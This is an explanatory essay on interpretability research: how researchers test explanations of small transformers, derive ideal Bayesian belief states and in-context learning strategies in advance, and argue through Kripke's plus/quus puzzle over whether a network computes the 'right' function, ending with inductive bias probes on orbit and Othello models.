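Testing the steps one at a time is not enough, because errors can add up. If each of ten steps fails on 2 per cent of inputs, the whole chain could fail on as many as 20 per cent.

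A random sample with no failures puts an upper limit on ε, the fraction of all inputs on which an explanation fails. The chance of seeing no failures in n random tests is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives a limit of about 3/n, which holds with 95 per cent confidence. With 80,000 tests and no failures, ε is at most 0.0000374.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. The transformer reads ten conditions, such as "x is true or y is false", and decides whether any assignment of true or false to the five variables meets them all. There are 32 possible assignments. The transformer was right on 99.76 per cent of test problems.

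In their account, the first layer gathers each condition into one place. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the conditions against particular choices, and the network outputs "yes" if any of these neurons is strongly active. The explanation of the first layer predicted its internal state on every test. But replacing the layer with the explanation could change up to 4.2 per cent of final answers, so the layer must also pass on something the explanation leaves out.

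They tried two descriptions of the neurons. In the simple one, a neuron becomes active if any choice on its list meets all the conditions. The other uses decision trees, which also allow some choices to make a neuron less active.

| Limit on ε | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Predicting the network's final answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

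The decision trees describe the neurons better, but the simple lists predict the final answer better, which is why the axioms test both.

They also tested the explanation of Nanda and colleagues' network. It passed perfectly when they treated internal states that led to the same later results as equal. But when they compared the states after rounding to one decimal place, the limit on ε for the middle step was 1, the highest possible value. This is another reason to doubt that the explanation is complete.

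Like faithfulness, the axioms test an explanation against the network, not against the right answers. Support for the correctness claim therefore has to come from the network's 99.76 per cent accuracy, measured against a separate program that solves the problems. Every such problem has a definite answer, so the remaining errors are real.

### One network, two specifications

Gross and colleagues write the statement they want to prove in a general form:

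average of score(right answer, network's answer) over the chosen inputs ≥ b

The proof concerns only the inequality. Someone must choose the inputs, the right answers and the scoring rule beforehand, and the proof does not show that one choice is better than another.

Gross and colleagues counted all lists of four numbers equally, and their bound of 95.3 per cent leaves almost 800,000 lists uncertified. If a user's lists came mostly from that group, the network's accuracy might be much lower than 95.3 per cent, though Gross and colleagues note that their method can handle other mixtures of inputs. The sampled limits for 2-SAT also depend on how Palumbo and colleagues generated their problems. Their method would become impractical for larger problems, because 50 variables can be set to true or false in about a million billion ways.

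Even when researchers can check every input, the result depends on which answers they count as right. Nanda and colleagues' network adds modulo 113, so it gives 17 for 70 + 60. If someone uses it for ordinary addition, that answer is wrong, and the network is right only when the total is below 113, which is true of 6,441 pairs. A complete check therefore proves an accuracy of 100 per cent under one specification and 50.4 per cent under the other, for the same weights. If the user only adds numbers up to 56, the two specifications agree on every input, so no test on those inputs would reveal the difference.

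A proof about GPT-2 small's recipient circuit would be limited in the same way. Even if it covered every sentence that Wang and colleagues' templates can produce, it would not cover passages in which both names occur twice.

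## Can the right solution be derived before looking inside the network?

Circuit researchers usually find a mechanism first and then look for a reason to call it right. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), the psychologist John Anderson proposed the opposite order for explaining human thinking. The method is called *rational analysis*, and it has six steps:

1. State the goal of the behaviour.
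2. Describe the environment in which it takes place.
3. Assume as little as possible about limits on computation.
4. Derive the best behaviour under those conditions.
5. Compare it with what people do.
6. If the two disagree, revise the earlier steps and try again.

Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this to forgetting in 1991. They reasoned that a memory is worth keeping easy to recall if it is likely to be needed soon. In newspaper headlines and parents' speech to children, a word was less likely to appear again the longer ago it had last appeared. This likelihood fell over time in much the same way as people's recall does, so forgetting may suit the environment.

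The first two steps largely correspond to Marr's "why" question. These steps involve guesswork when researchers study people, but researchers choose a small network's training objective and generate its data, so they can specify both exactly.

### When thinking costs more than it gains

The third step matters because the best possible answer may be too expensive to work out. *Resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, makes that expense part of the problem. It looks for the procedure that maximises

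expected benefit − cost of computation

Suppose a bag holds seven balls of one colour and three of another, and you win £1 for guessing which colour is more common. You may take out a ball, look at it and put it back as often as you like. One look gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and the majority of three looks is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If each look costs 5p, one look earns 65p on average and three earn 63.4p. If each look costs 1p, one earns 69p and three earn 75.4p.

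So at 5p a look, someone who looks once and is wrong 30 per cent of the time does better than someone who looks three times. At 1p a look, looking only once is careless. OECS describes a similar procedure, in which people might approximate an ideal by imagining a few possible outcomes instead of calculating them all. Ku and colleagues add that departures from the ideal can be clues to the mechanism. But an observer who doesn't know the price of a look can't tell whether looking once was sensible.

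### Predicting a coin that someone keeps swapping

Some prediction problems are simple enough to solve completely in advance. Suppose someone has a red coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time and a blue coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. They pick a coin at random and start tossing it. After each toss there is a 10 per cent chance that they swap coins. You hear only the results.

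The first result is heads. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the red coin produced it is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Allowing for a swap, the chance that the next toss uses the red coin is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The ideal probability of heads on that toss is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. The same steps give the ideal probability after every toss.

| Results so far | Chance that the red coin is next | Ideal probability of heads |
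|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Heads | 74% | 64.4% |
| Heads, heads | 83.5% | 70.1% |
| Heads, heads, tails | 54.7% | 52.8% |
| Tails, heads, heads | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The last two rows contain the same results in a different order, so a predictor that only counts heads and tails can't be ideal. Even the ideal predictor makes mistakes. After two heads it should predict heads, and it will be wrong about 30 per cent of the time, which is the lowest error rate possible from the results alone.

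This is a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between states that the observer can't see and produces visible symbols as it goes. The observer's probabilities for the hidden states are called a *belief state*. If η is the current list of probabilities, and T(x) is a table giving the chance of moving from each state to each other state while producing symbol x, then

new belief = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x))

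For the first heads, ηT(x) is (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum of 0.5 gives 74 and 26 per cent. The belief state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. Researchers can therefore say what a network should compute, and why, before anyone trains it. They still have to show the mechanism, which circuit researchers usually have first.

### Looking for beliefs in the residual stream

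In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these probabilities in small transformers. Their main process has three hidden states and three symbols. It stays in the same state 90 per cent of the time, and each state has its own most likely symbol, which it produces 85 per cent of the time. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that follow from all possible sequences form an intricate fractal, which would be hard to match by accident.

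The transformer learned only to predict the next symbol. Shai and colleagues then ran it on every possible input, recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream, and fitted a linear regression from those numbers to the three ideal probabilities. The regression reproduced the fractal with an average squared error of about 0.0004. It worked nearly as well when they fitted it on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the ideal probabilities among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce a fractal from just any data.

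A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. Beliefs can therefore differ even when they give the same odds for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between ideal beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the distances between the network's representations, while the distances between ideal next-symbol predictions accounted for 31 per cent. They found the match with ideal beliefs only when they combined the residual streams of all the layers.

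These are good results for a prediction made in advance, but they only show what a regression can recover from the network. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### Readable does not mean used

Later work shows how much that gap matters. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on processes with four hidden states, and all of them predicted almost ideally. A regression could read the beliefs about equally well from these transformers and from identical untrained ones. It did as well or better from a list of the last four symbols. Presumably an untrained network still carries recent symbols forward, and the regression works out the beliefs from those. This can't fully explain the result for Shai and colleagues' network, because the fit improved as that network trained.

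In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) altered that network's residual stream so that the regression would give a different belief, then checked whether the network's prediction changed to match. With an ordinary regression like the original one, the prediction hardly changed.

The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each independent direction in the residual stream,

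weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty)

An ordinary regression has no penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.1, and another has a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.0001. Dividing covariance by variance gives weights of 0.1 and 100, so the regression puts almost all its weight on a direction that barely varies. Adding a penalty of 0.01 to each variance changes the weights to about 0.1 and 0.01. In the real network, a single direction with almost no variance had 91.5 per cent of the ordinary regression's squared weight, but changing that direction had no effect.

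Adding a penalty to the regression increased its squared error in reading beliefs about 40-fold, but made it about 100 times better at changing the output in the predicted way. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by how well the result steered the network, so some of the improvement in steering comes from that choice. Still, the penalized regression's directions were fairly close to those found by a separate method trained only on steering, while the original regression's were almost at right angles to them. The network therefore seems to use something like the ideal beliefs, though the original regression found the wrong directions for them.

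The match with the ideal may also have a limit. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on the same process for ten times as long as the original study, and the error in their beliefs kept falling. In one transformer trained for 100 times as long, the error eventually rose and then seemed to level off. A finite transformer can't calculate the Bayesian answer exactly, so this one may be settling on the closest version it can compute or on something slightly different, and a single run isn't enough to tell which.

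### What attention can compute

The ideal update works one symbol at a time, because each belief depends on the one before, but an attention layer handles all the positions at once and adds up a contribution from each earlier symbol. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives how belief updating works under that restriction. The constrained update starts from the long-run average and adds a separate correction for each symbol, as if that symbol were the only one observed.

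In the coin example, heads on the last toss raises the chance of red from 50 to 74 per cent, a correction of 24 points. The correction is 0.8 times as large for each toss further back, because the coin may have changed since. Tails has the opposite effect.

| Results so far | Ideal chance that red is next | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 74% | 74% |
| Heads, heads | 83.5% | 93.2% |
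| Heads, heads, tails | 54.7% | 60.6% |
| Heads, heads, heads | 86.2% | 108.6% |

The final sum can't be a probability, so something has to correct it. In Piotrowski and colleagues' one-layer transformers, the residual stream closely resembled the pattern of sums after attention, and the ideal beliefs after the multilayer perceptron. The attention weights also decreased with distance at the predicted rate.

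The best test involved processes that usually leave their current state. An earlier symbol should then count for a state at one step, against it at the next, and for it again after that. The theory explains why this takes two heads. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't alternate in this way, but two heads with opposite effects can. One-head transformers predicted worse on such processes, and transformers with a second head reached the predicted solution.

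However, Piotrowski and colleagues derived part of this only after looking inside a trained network. They noticed how quickly its attention faded, assumed that the network was carrying out the restricted update, and then derived the further consequences. They did not explain how the perceptron turns the sums into beliefs, and the sums matched less well when each symbol revealed a lot about the state.

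Networks may also learn a smaller representation instead of a more accurate one. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each symbol combined the outputs of five hidden processes with three states each. Tracking every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. When the processes were independent, separate tracking lost no accuracy, and 11 dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation in the trained network. Replacing some symbols with random ones made separate tracking less accurate. The networks' representations still fell to about ten dimensions early in training, then expanded later if the noise was strong enough. Someone who derived only the most accurate solution would not have predicted the early stage.

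### Two right answers to the same examples

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called *in-context learning*. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tries to derive how small transformers would do this. In one of its three tasks, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. During training, every sequence of draws comes from one urn in a fixed set.

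They compared the network with two Bayesian predictors. The *memorising predictor* assumes the urn is one of those in training. The *generalising predictor* assumes the urn could contain any mixture of colours. Suppose there are two training urns, one 90 per cent red and the other 20 per cent red, and the balls drawn so far are red, red and blue. The first urn produces that sequence with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The memorising predictor therefore gives the first urn a weight of about 72 per cent and predicts red with a probability of 70 per cent. The generalising predictor adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the count, so it predicts red with a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60 per cent.

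Each predictor is optimal for a different problem. The memorising predictor is the best possible on the training urns. But as more balls were drawn from a new urn that is half red, it would settle on the 20 per cent urn, while the generalising predictor would approach the right answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's output as a weighted average of the two. The log odds in favour of memorising are

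η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2

where N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data. K_M and K_G measure how complex the two predictors are, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. The memorising predictor has to store every urn, so K_M grows with the number of urns. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

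Suppose α is 0.5, the complexity term is 5 and the loss term is 2 after 1,000 training steps. Then η is −3 and memorising gets a weight of about 5 per cent. After 16,000 steps the loss term has grown fourfold to 8, so η is 3 and the weight is about 95 per cent. In the example with the two urns, the predicted probability of red would rise from 60.5 to 69.7 per cent. This shift towards memorising matches a pattern that had puzzled researchers, in which a network first learns a general method and later replaces it with one that works only on its training tasks.

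The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the networks' outputs under some conditions and predicted the outputs under others, without using the networks' weights. On a task of learning straight-line relationships from examples, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variation on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97 on the urns, and the average agreement on a classification task was 0.92. The formula also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks, although the last two measured times departed from the predicted curve.

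It is less clear how much of this came from theory alone. Wurgaft and colleagues chose the two predictors partly because earlier studies had found networks behaving like them. The formula also doesn't apply to the earliest part of training, when networks behave like neither predictor. The tests used sequences from the training tasks, so they don't show that the formula predicts what a network will do with a new urn.

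### From predictors to circuits

A formula may predict a network's outputs but misdescribe how the network produces them. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the mechanisms that transformers use in a similar task. Each training sequence came from one of K Markov chains, in which every symbol depends only on the one before. They compared two-layer transformers with four Bayesian predictors. Each predictor either memorises or generalises, and uses the frequencies of either single symbols or neighbouring pairs.

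Tracing the networks revealed a different circuit for each predictor. The best generalising circuit is an induction head, which here averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current symbol. The best memorising circuit summarises all the neighbouring pairs in the sequence as one list of numbers that identifies the chain. A perceptron then uses this list to recall the chain's probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one sequence's list with another's, the network's predictions followed the second sequence's chain. This is good evidence that the network first identifies the chain and then looks up the answer, as the memorising predictor does.

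With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks went straight to memorising, and with more, they formed an induction head. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a race between the circuits for the two solutions. When they slowed only the induction head's learning, the boundary moved to about twice as many chains. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the boundary moved about tenfold. At 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights could learn either solution.

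Slowing down one circuit doesn't change the data, the objective or the complexity of either solution, so a trade-off between loss and complexity isn't enough to predict this boundary. A theorist could account for the difference by giving the induction head a larger complexity penalty, but that penalty would then only measure how long the circuit takes to learn. Complexity may matter more at a second boundary. Gibson and colleagues estimate that networks never memorise beyond about 7,000 chains, and suggest that the memorising circuit can't store any more.

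### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that rational accounts of the mind are too easy to fit, because a theorist who has seen the data can adjust a model's goal, prior beliefs or penalties until almost any behaviour looks optimal. The title compares such accounts to Rudyard Kipling's stories, one of which explains how the leopard got its spots. Bowers and Davis also complained that researchers rarely test these accounts against simpler theories that do not assume optimal behaviour.

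The coin example shows how easily this can happen. After two heads, the ideal probability of another is 70.1 per cent. Suppose someone says 60 per cent. A theorist could call this a mistake, or propose that the person expects the coins to change places 28 per cent of the time instead of 10, in which case 60 is exactly right. A theorist could also say that a careful calculation wasn't worth the effort. The sixth step of Anderson's method allows any of these revisions.

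Defenders of Bayesian models, including Thomas Griffiths and Nick Chater, replied that particular models are refutable, even though the general framework isn't meant to be. A model makes a risky prediction if the theorist fixes its assumptions beforehand. Someone who expects frequent swaps should also react less to a long run of heads, so the theorist can use one set of answers to estimate the swap rate a person expects, then test that estimate on another set. Better still, the theorist can measure the environment directly, as Kim and Burge did with their laser scans of outdoor scenes.

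This is a convincing defence of the models that meet the standard. It doesn't apply to a model whose author chose the prior to fit the same answers the model then explains. Passing the test on new answers shows that the person holds the prior consistently, but the prior can still be false, as it is for someone who always expects 28 per cent from these coins.

### How far known data and a known objective help

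With small networks, researchers can remove much of this freedom. Shai and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they could not have explained a failure by changing the swap rate. They also knew the training objective. Their ideal beliefs had no adjustable quantities, although the regression used to look for them had many.

The penalty for complexity is harder to specify. Nobody knows in advance how strongly a transformer penalises a complex solution, so Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit the exponent β. Its fitted value fell as they made the perceptrons wider, and they suggest that larger networks penalise complexity less. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is the same behaviour they fitted the formula to. In their favour, the same three numbers had to fit behaviour across many stages of training and many numbers of tasks, and the formula did worse when they removed its assumptions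 about the penalty.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) gave a similar explanation for why networks generalise before memorising. They estimated complexity from the trained networks, using a quantity called the local learning coefficient, rather than fitting a complexity penalty. The estimates supported the trade-off. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that this method gives only a qualitative account, because it can't measure the complexity of an ideal predictor. Their own predictions are precise but rely on a fitted penalty.

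The objection applies less to Piotrowski and colleagues' restriction on attention than to either, because this restriction comes from the architecture. Attention weights can't be negative in any transformer of this kind, so the need for a second head did not depend on a number the researchers could adjust.

The choice of problem also remains open. The training objective favours the memorising predictor on the urns, but a user with a new urn would want the generalising one. Some earlier researchers called the generalising solution non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it can be optimal for a learner that prefers simple solutions. That preference may well explain why the network learned the generalising solution, but it makes both solutions rational at different times, so a user can't rely on it to decide which one is right.

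For large language models, the data are also much less certain. Companies often keep their training text private, and even with all of it, nobody could calculate the ideal prediction for ordinary English. Researchers sometimes work backwards from a model's answers instead. Ku and colleagues describe a study that assumed GPT-4 was making Bayesian predictions about how long things last, and used its answers to infer the durations behind those predictions. This method can reveal the assumptions built into a model's predictions, but the same answers can't also show that the predictions are optimal. Showing that would require comparing the inferred durations with how long the things really last.

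## Why is correctness harder to show than existence?

Correctness is sometimes easier to show than existence. For a network that adds modulo 113, researchers can check correctness against a table of all 12,769 answers, but they are still revising their account of the procedure the network uses. In language models, correctness has mostly been harder to show. There is good evidence for much of the procedure in the GPT-2 circuits that predict years and recipients, but very little that either circuit computes the right function. Perhaps researchers have put less work into specifications. But there are also four arguments, some better than others, that the difficulty lies in the claim of correctness itself.

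### Plus and quus

The best known comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" she has always meant another function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant the other function instead of plus, she should have answered 5. All her previous sums fit both functions. The sceptic grants that her memory and reasoning are perfect, and asks only what fact about her makes plus the function she meant.

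The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out two problems with the answer that she means plus because she is disposed to give sums. First, some numbers are too large for anyone to add in a lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those. Second, people make systematic mistakes. Someone who never carries, for example, will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions define the function, 28 is the right answer to the question as she means it, and she can't make a mistake at all.

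Researchers who study networks have some extra evidence about the procedure, because they can look inside. A network that computed quus would presumably need some part that responds when a number reaches 57, and ablation might find it. (Several mechanisms can still pass the same tests.)

Kripke's sceptic also threatens the correctness claim less than it seems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which 125 is correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anyone means by "+", and it is the right reply to "What is 68 + 57?" if "+" stands for addition. The sceptic disputes only the second. An engineer who needs a network to add can therefore specify addition and check the network's answers against it, without asking what the network "means". The engineer still faces the ordinary problem that correct answers on some inputs don't guarantee correct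 answers on the others. The sceptic's question becomes pressing when a researcher claims to have found out what a circuit is *for* and nobody specified that in advance.

### Which outputs are malfunctions?

*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs, from a transcript, a 1984 lecture in which Kripke made a related point about machines. No real machine multiplies perfectly, because every machine sometimes makes errors and eventually breaks. Whether a machine has gone wrong depends on what it should do, and its gears and wires don't determine that. So we can't establish that it is a multiplier just by saying that it would give the right product if nothing went wrong. Burgess concludes that malfunction is a relation between a machine and a program, so a machine can fail as an implementation of one program while working perfectly as an implementation of another.

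An eight-digit pocket calculator shows "E" for 99,999,999 + 1. This is a failure if its task is to add any two numbers, but correct if its task is to add when the result fits in eight digits and show "E" otherwise. We rarely notice that we are choosing between these tasks because we know what the manufacturer wanted. Kripke contrasts this with a machine that just fell from the sky, which has no manufacturer whose intention could settle the choice.

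A trained network is only partly designed. Engineers chose the training objective, so GPT-2 small can be judged on how well it predicts text. But nobody designed its recipient circuit, so there is no blueprint specifying whether the circuit is for finding recipients or for avoiding repeated names. If both names occur twice and the model picks the giver, the circuit has malfunctioned if it is for finding recipients, but it may be working normally if it is for avoiding repeated names.

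*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual account of physical computation escapes Kripke's criticism and isn't circular. If that is right, there can be a fact about which function a network computes, but whether it is the function anyone needs is a separate question.

### Can training history settle it?

Biologists attribute functions to things that nobody designed. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but most people would say that only the pumping is its function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan defends the influential view that a thing's function is what it was selected for. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan, 1990) uses this idea to answer the sceptic.

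Male hoverflies chase females by turning according to how fast an image moves across the eye. A sceptic could propose a "bent" rule that is the same except that the fly should destroy itself at certain speeds that have never occurred. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote the reply that the bent rule fits every successful past chase, but the fly's ancestors did not succeed *because* their behaviour matched it, so following it is not the behaviour's purpose.

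Burgess would reject this reply, since he holds that natural selection explains what a heart does but gives it no purpose. That dispute matters less for networks. Training changes the weights in ways that reduce the loss, and a special clause for numbers above 57 would not have reduced the loss on any example. This seems a good reason to set quus aside.

Judging a network's algorithm by its training history ignores any part of the intended rule that made no difference in training, and people sometimes need that part. Suppose an engineer who uses the Gregorian calendar trains a network to recognise leap years, with examples from 1901 to 2099. The only century year in that range is 2000, which was a leap year, so the exception for century years never matters. The training history therefore supports the rule "divisible by four". By that standard, the network is right to call 2100 a leap year,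 although it isn't one in the Gregorian calendar.

Suppose a second engineer, who uses the Julian calendar, trains a network on the same years in the same order, from the same starting weights. The two calendars give the same labels for these years, so the finished networks are identical. Both classify 2100 as a leap year, which is wrong by the first engineer's calendar but right by the second's. Since the weights and training examples are the same in both cases, we can't use them to determine which engineer's standard applies.

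History can also support two functions at once. The hoverfly's turning rule exists because it helped males catch females, so one can judge a chase by whether the fly followed the rule or by whether it caught a female. If GPT-2 learned to avoid repeated names because this helped it predict recipients, one can likewise judge its recipient circuit by whether it avoids the repeated name or by whether it predicts the recipient. These two tests give different results exactly where the circuit makes errors.

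### Is the simplest function the right one?

The philosopher David Lewis had a different answer to the sceptic. He called quadding "worse by a disjunction" because it means doing one thing for small numbers and another for large ones, instead of going on in the same way as adding does. He thought that some properties mark real divisions in nature, and that our words refer to the most natural properties that fit our use of them. In 2023, James Shaw defended a less metaphysical version, in which we mean addition because it is the most regular continuation of the sums we have clearly got right.

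Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity. That objection applies to networks too, since modular multiplication looked messy until researchers rewrote the numbers as powers. Another standard objection is that simplicity can't explain how people know what they mean by "plus", because they know it without comparing hypotheses about themselves. This objection doesn't apply to networks, because researchers do have to infer what a network computes, and preferring simpler hypotheses is a normal part of inference.

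Simplicity can at best help to identify the function a network computes, not show that this function is right for the task. For example, "divisible by four" is a simpler rule for leap years than the Gregorian one, but it wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year.

### Nobody can ablate a standard

Experiments can test a claim about a mechanism. If researchers believe that a head carries a name forward, and replacing the head's output changes nothing, the result casts doubt on their claim. No comparable experiment can test the standard for a right answer, because changing the standard changes the network's score without changing its activations.

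The field's definitions reflect the difference between existence and correctness. Explanatory faithfulness, for example, requires only that an explanation match the network's own steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may rely on memorised answers or faulty heuristics, and a perfectly faithful explanation would then describe those.

Still, this argument proves less than it seems to, because most of a normative account consists of factual claims that researchers can test. For example, Marr's account of stereo vision assumes that most surfaces are smooth, which researchers can check with a laser scanner.

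Researchers can also change the problem and train a new network. Suppose they think GPT-2 avoids repeated names because the repeated name in its training text usually belongs to the giver. They could train a second model on text in which recipients' names are repeated as often as givers' names, and check whether it still avoids repeated names. The result would help show which regularity in the text made the procedure useful to learn.

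Experiments cannot determine which purpose a network should serve, so someone has to choose. A prediction of five days in hospital may be useful to a manager planning beds but mislead a relative offering a lift home.

### Moving the boundary after the errors are in

Any network is correct if the specification is "whatever this network does". A researcher can get close to that specification in small steps that each look reasonable. For example, after GPT-2's year circuit fails on sentences with swapped verbs, the researcher can exclude those sentences from its task, then exclude something else after the next failure.

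Some theories of human thought start from optimal behaviour. In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, Love (2015) raises a version of the just-so story objection against them, because researchers can revise the assumed goal or environment when a theory fails.

A small calculation shows how easily it can happen by accident. Suppose a network makes five errors, scattered at random. Afterwards, the researcher considers 20 unrelated ways of describing a sentence, such as "long" or "contains a place name", and each description fits half of all sentences. The chance that any one description fits all five errors is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

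1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 47 per cent

So about half the time, the researcher would find a "boundary" that contains every error. Narrow boundaries are much harder to find by luck. If each description fitted only a tenth of sentences, the chance of finding one would be about 1 in 5,000.

Researchers can also fit their description of a procedure to their data, and the loose rules for Llama's arithmetic neurons came close to this. But a new description leads to new predictions about the effects of ablation, while redrawing the task's boundary removes failures from the count and may not lead to any other predictions.

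If researchers fix the specification before they look inside the network, the argument has almost no force. Often they can't, because they don't know what problem a circuit might solve until they have looked. In that case, they can form the specification from one set of inputs and test it on a new set. They can also ask people who haven't seen the network's answers to mark which of the new inputs are ambiguous.

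Researchers who start without a theory still face this problem. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers who work upwards from a network's parts still choose which behaviour to study and which parts to examine. These choices rest on assumptions, which are harder to check when they are left unstated.

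### The inputs that matter are rare

If two candidate problems had different answers on common inputs, training would usually have pushed the network towards one of them. So the inputs that separate the remaining candidates tend to be unusual. Suppose they make up one sentence in 100,000. Even if each error adds 5 to the loss on that sentence, the average loss rises by only 0.00005, so training does little to correct the errors. A random test of 10,000 sentences has only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of these inputs.

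Researchers can test a network on unusual sentences they write themselves, but the network may then use a different mechanism. For example, GPT-2 small completed "1732 is smaller than 17" incorrectly, but it used other attention heads and perceptrons instead of its year circuit. The error is therefore weak evidence about whether the year circuit is correct.

A test on unusual inputs must therefore check both whether the answer is right and whether the same mechanism produced it. This takes more work, but Hanna and colleagues did both when they swapped the verbs in their sentences about wars, so the wrong answers count against the year circuit in particular.

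### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduce another way to distinguish between candidate problems. They teach a trained network a new task from a few examples and see how it generalizes. Many functions fit any small set of examples, and the ones a learner tends to choose are its *inductive bias*, so they call the method an *inductive bias probe*.

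In one of Vafa and colleagues' experiments, a marker moves along a row of five positions. A network reads a list of moves (left, right or stay) and learns to predict a legal next move. If the marker starts at position 1, "right" and "right, right, left" both take it to position 2. Vafa and colleagues gave every position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled lists, and recorded the labels it predicted for other lists. They repeated this 100 times with new labels.

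A network that extrapolates from the marker's position should *respect* the state, by giving the same label to any two lists that end in the same place, and *distinguish* states, by often giving different labels to lists that end in different places. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, although its preferred next move had always been legal. An older kind of network, which reads one move at a time, scored better, at 0.78 and 0.92.

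The main experiment was about planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler used ellipses to predict their paths. Isaac Newton later derived those paths from masses and forces, which also explained much else. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a solar system with up to ten planets, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

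They then ran the probe with 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which make up the state in Newton's theory. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

Next they trained it further to predict the force of gravity itself, which follows the law

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

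where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They supplied 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they gave a comparison model the true masses and distances, the same search found Newton's law every time.

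The larger test was a little unfair because the positions did not contain everything the law requires. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly does. This can't explain the failure in our own solar system, though, because there Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels out the planet's mass. The network also did badly when they trained it on pairs of bodies with more similar masses.

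Whether the network's solution is correct depends on the problem. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another and calculated each path from Kepler's equation, so a procedure that fitted ellipses would be a good solution for predicting positions. But the network's solution is useless for working out forces. Its near-perfect score in predicting positions could not distinguish a solution that only predicts positions from one that also gives the forces.

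Vafa and colleagues also tested whether networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello track the legal next moves instead of the full board. Different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards as alike. When one network reconstructed a board incorrectly, the legal moves on its version often still matched those on the real board. We would expect this if the training task required the networks to identify legal moves but not to track the board. On the two main scores, a transformer trained on Othello games did no better than one that started the new tasks with random weights.

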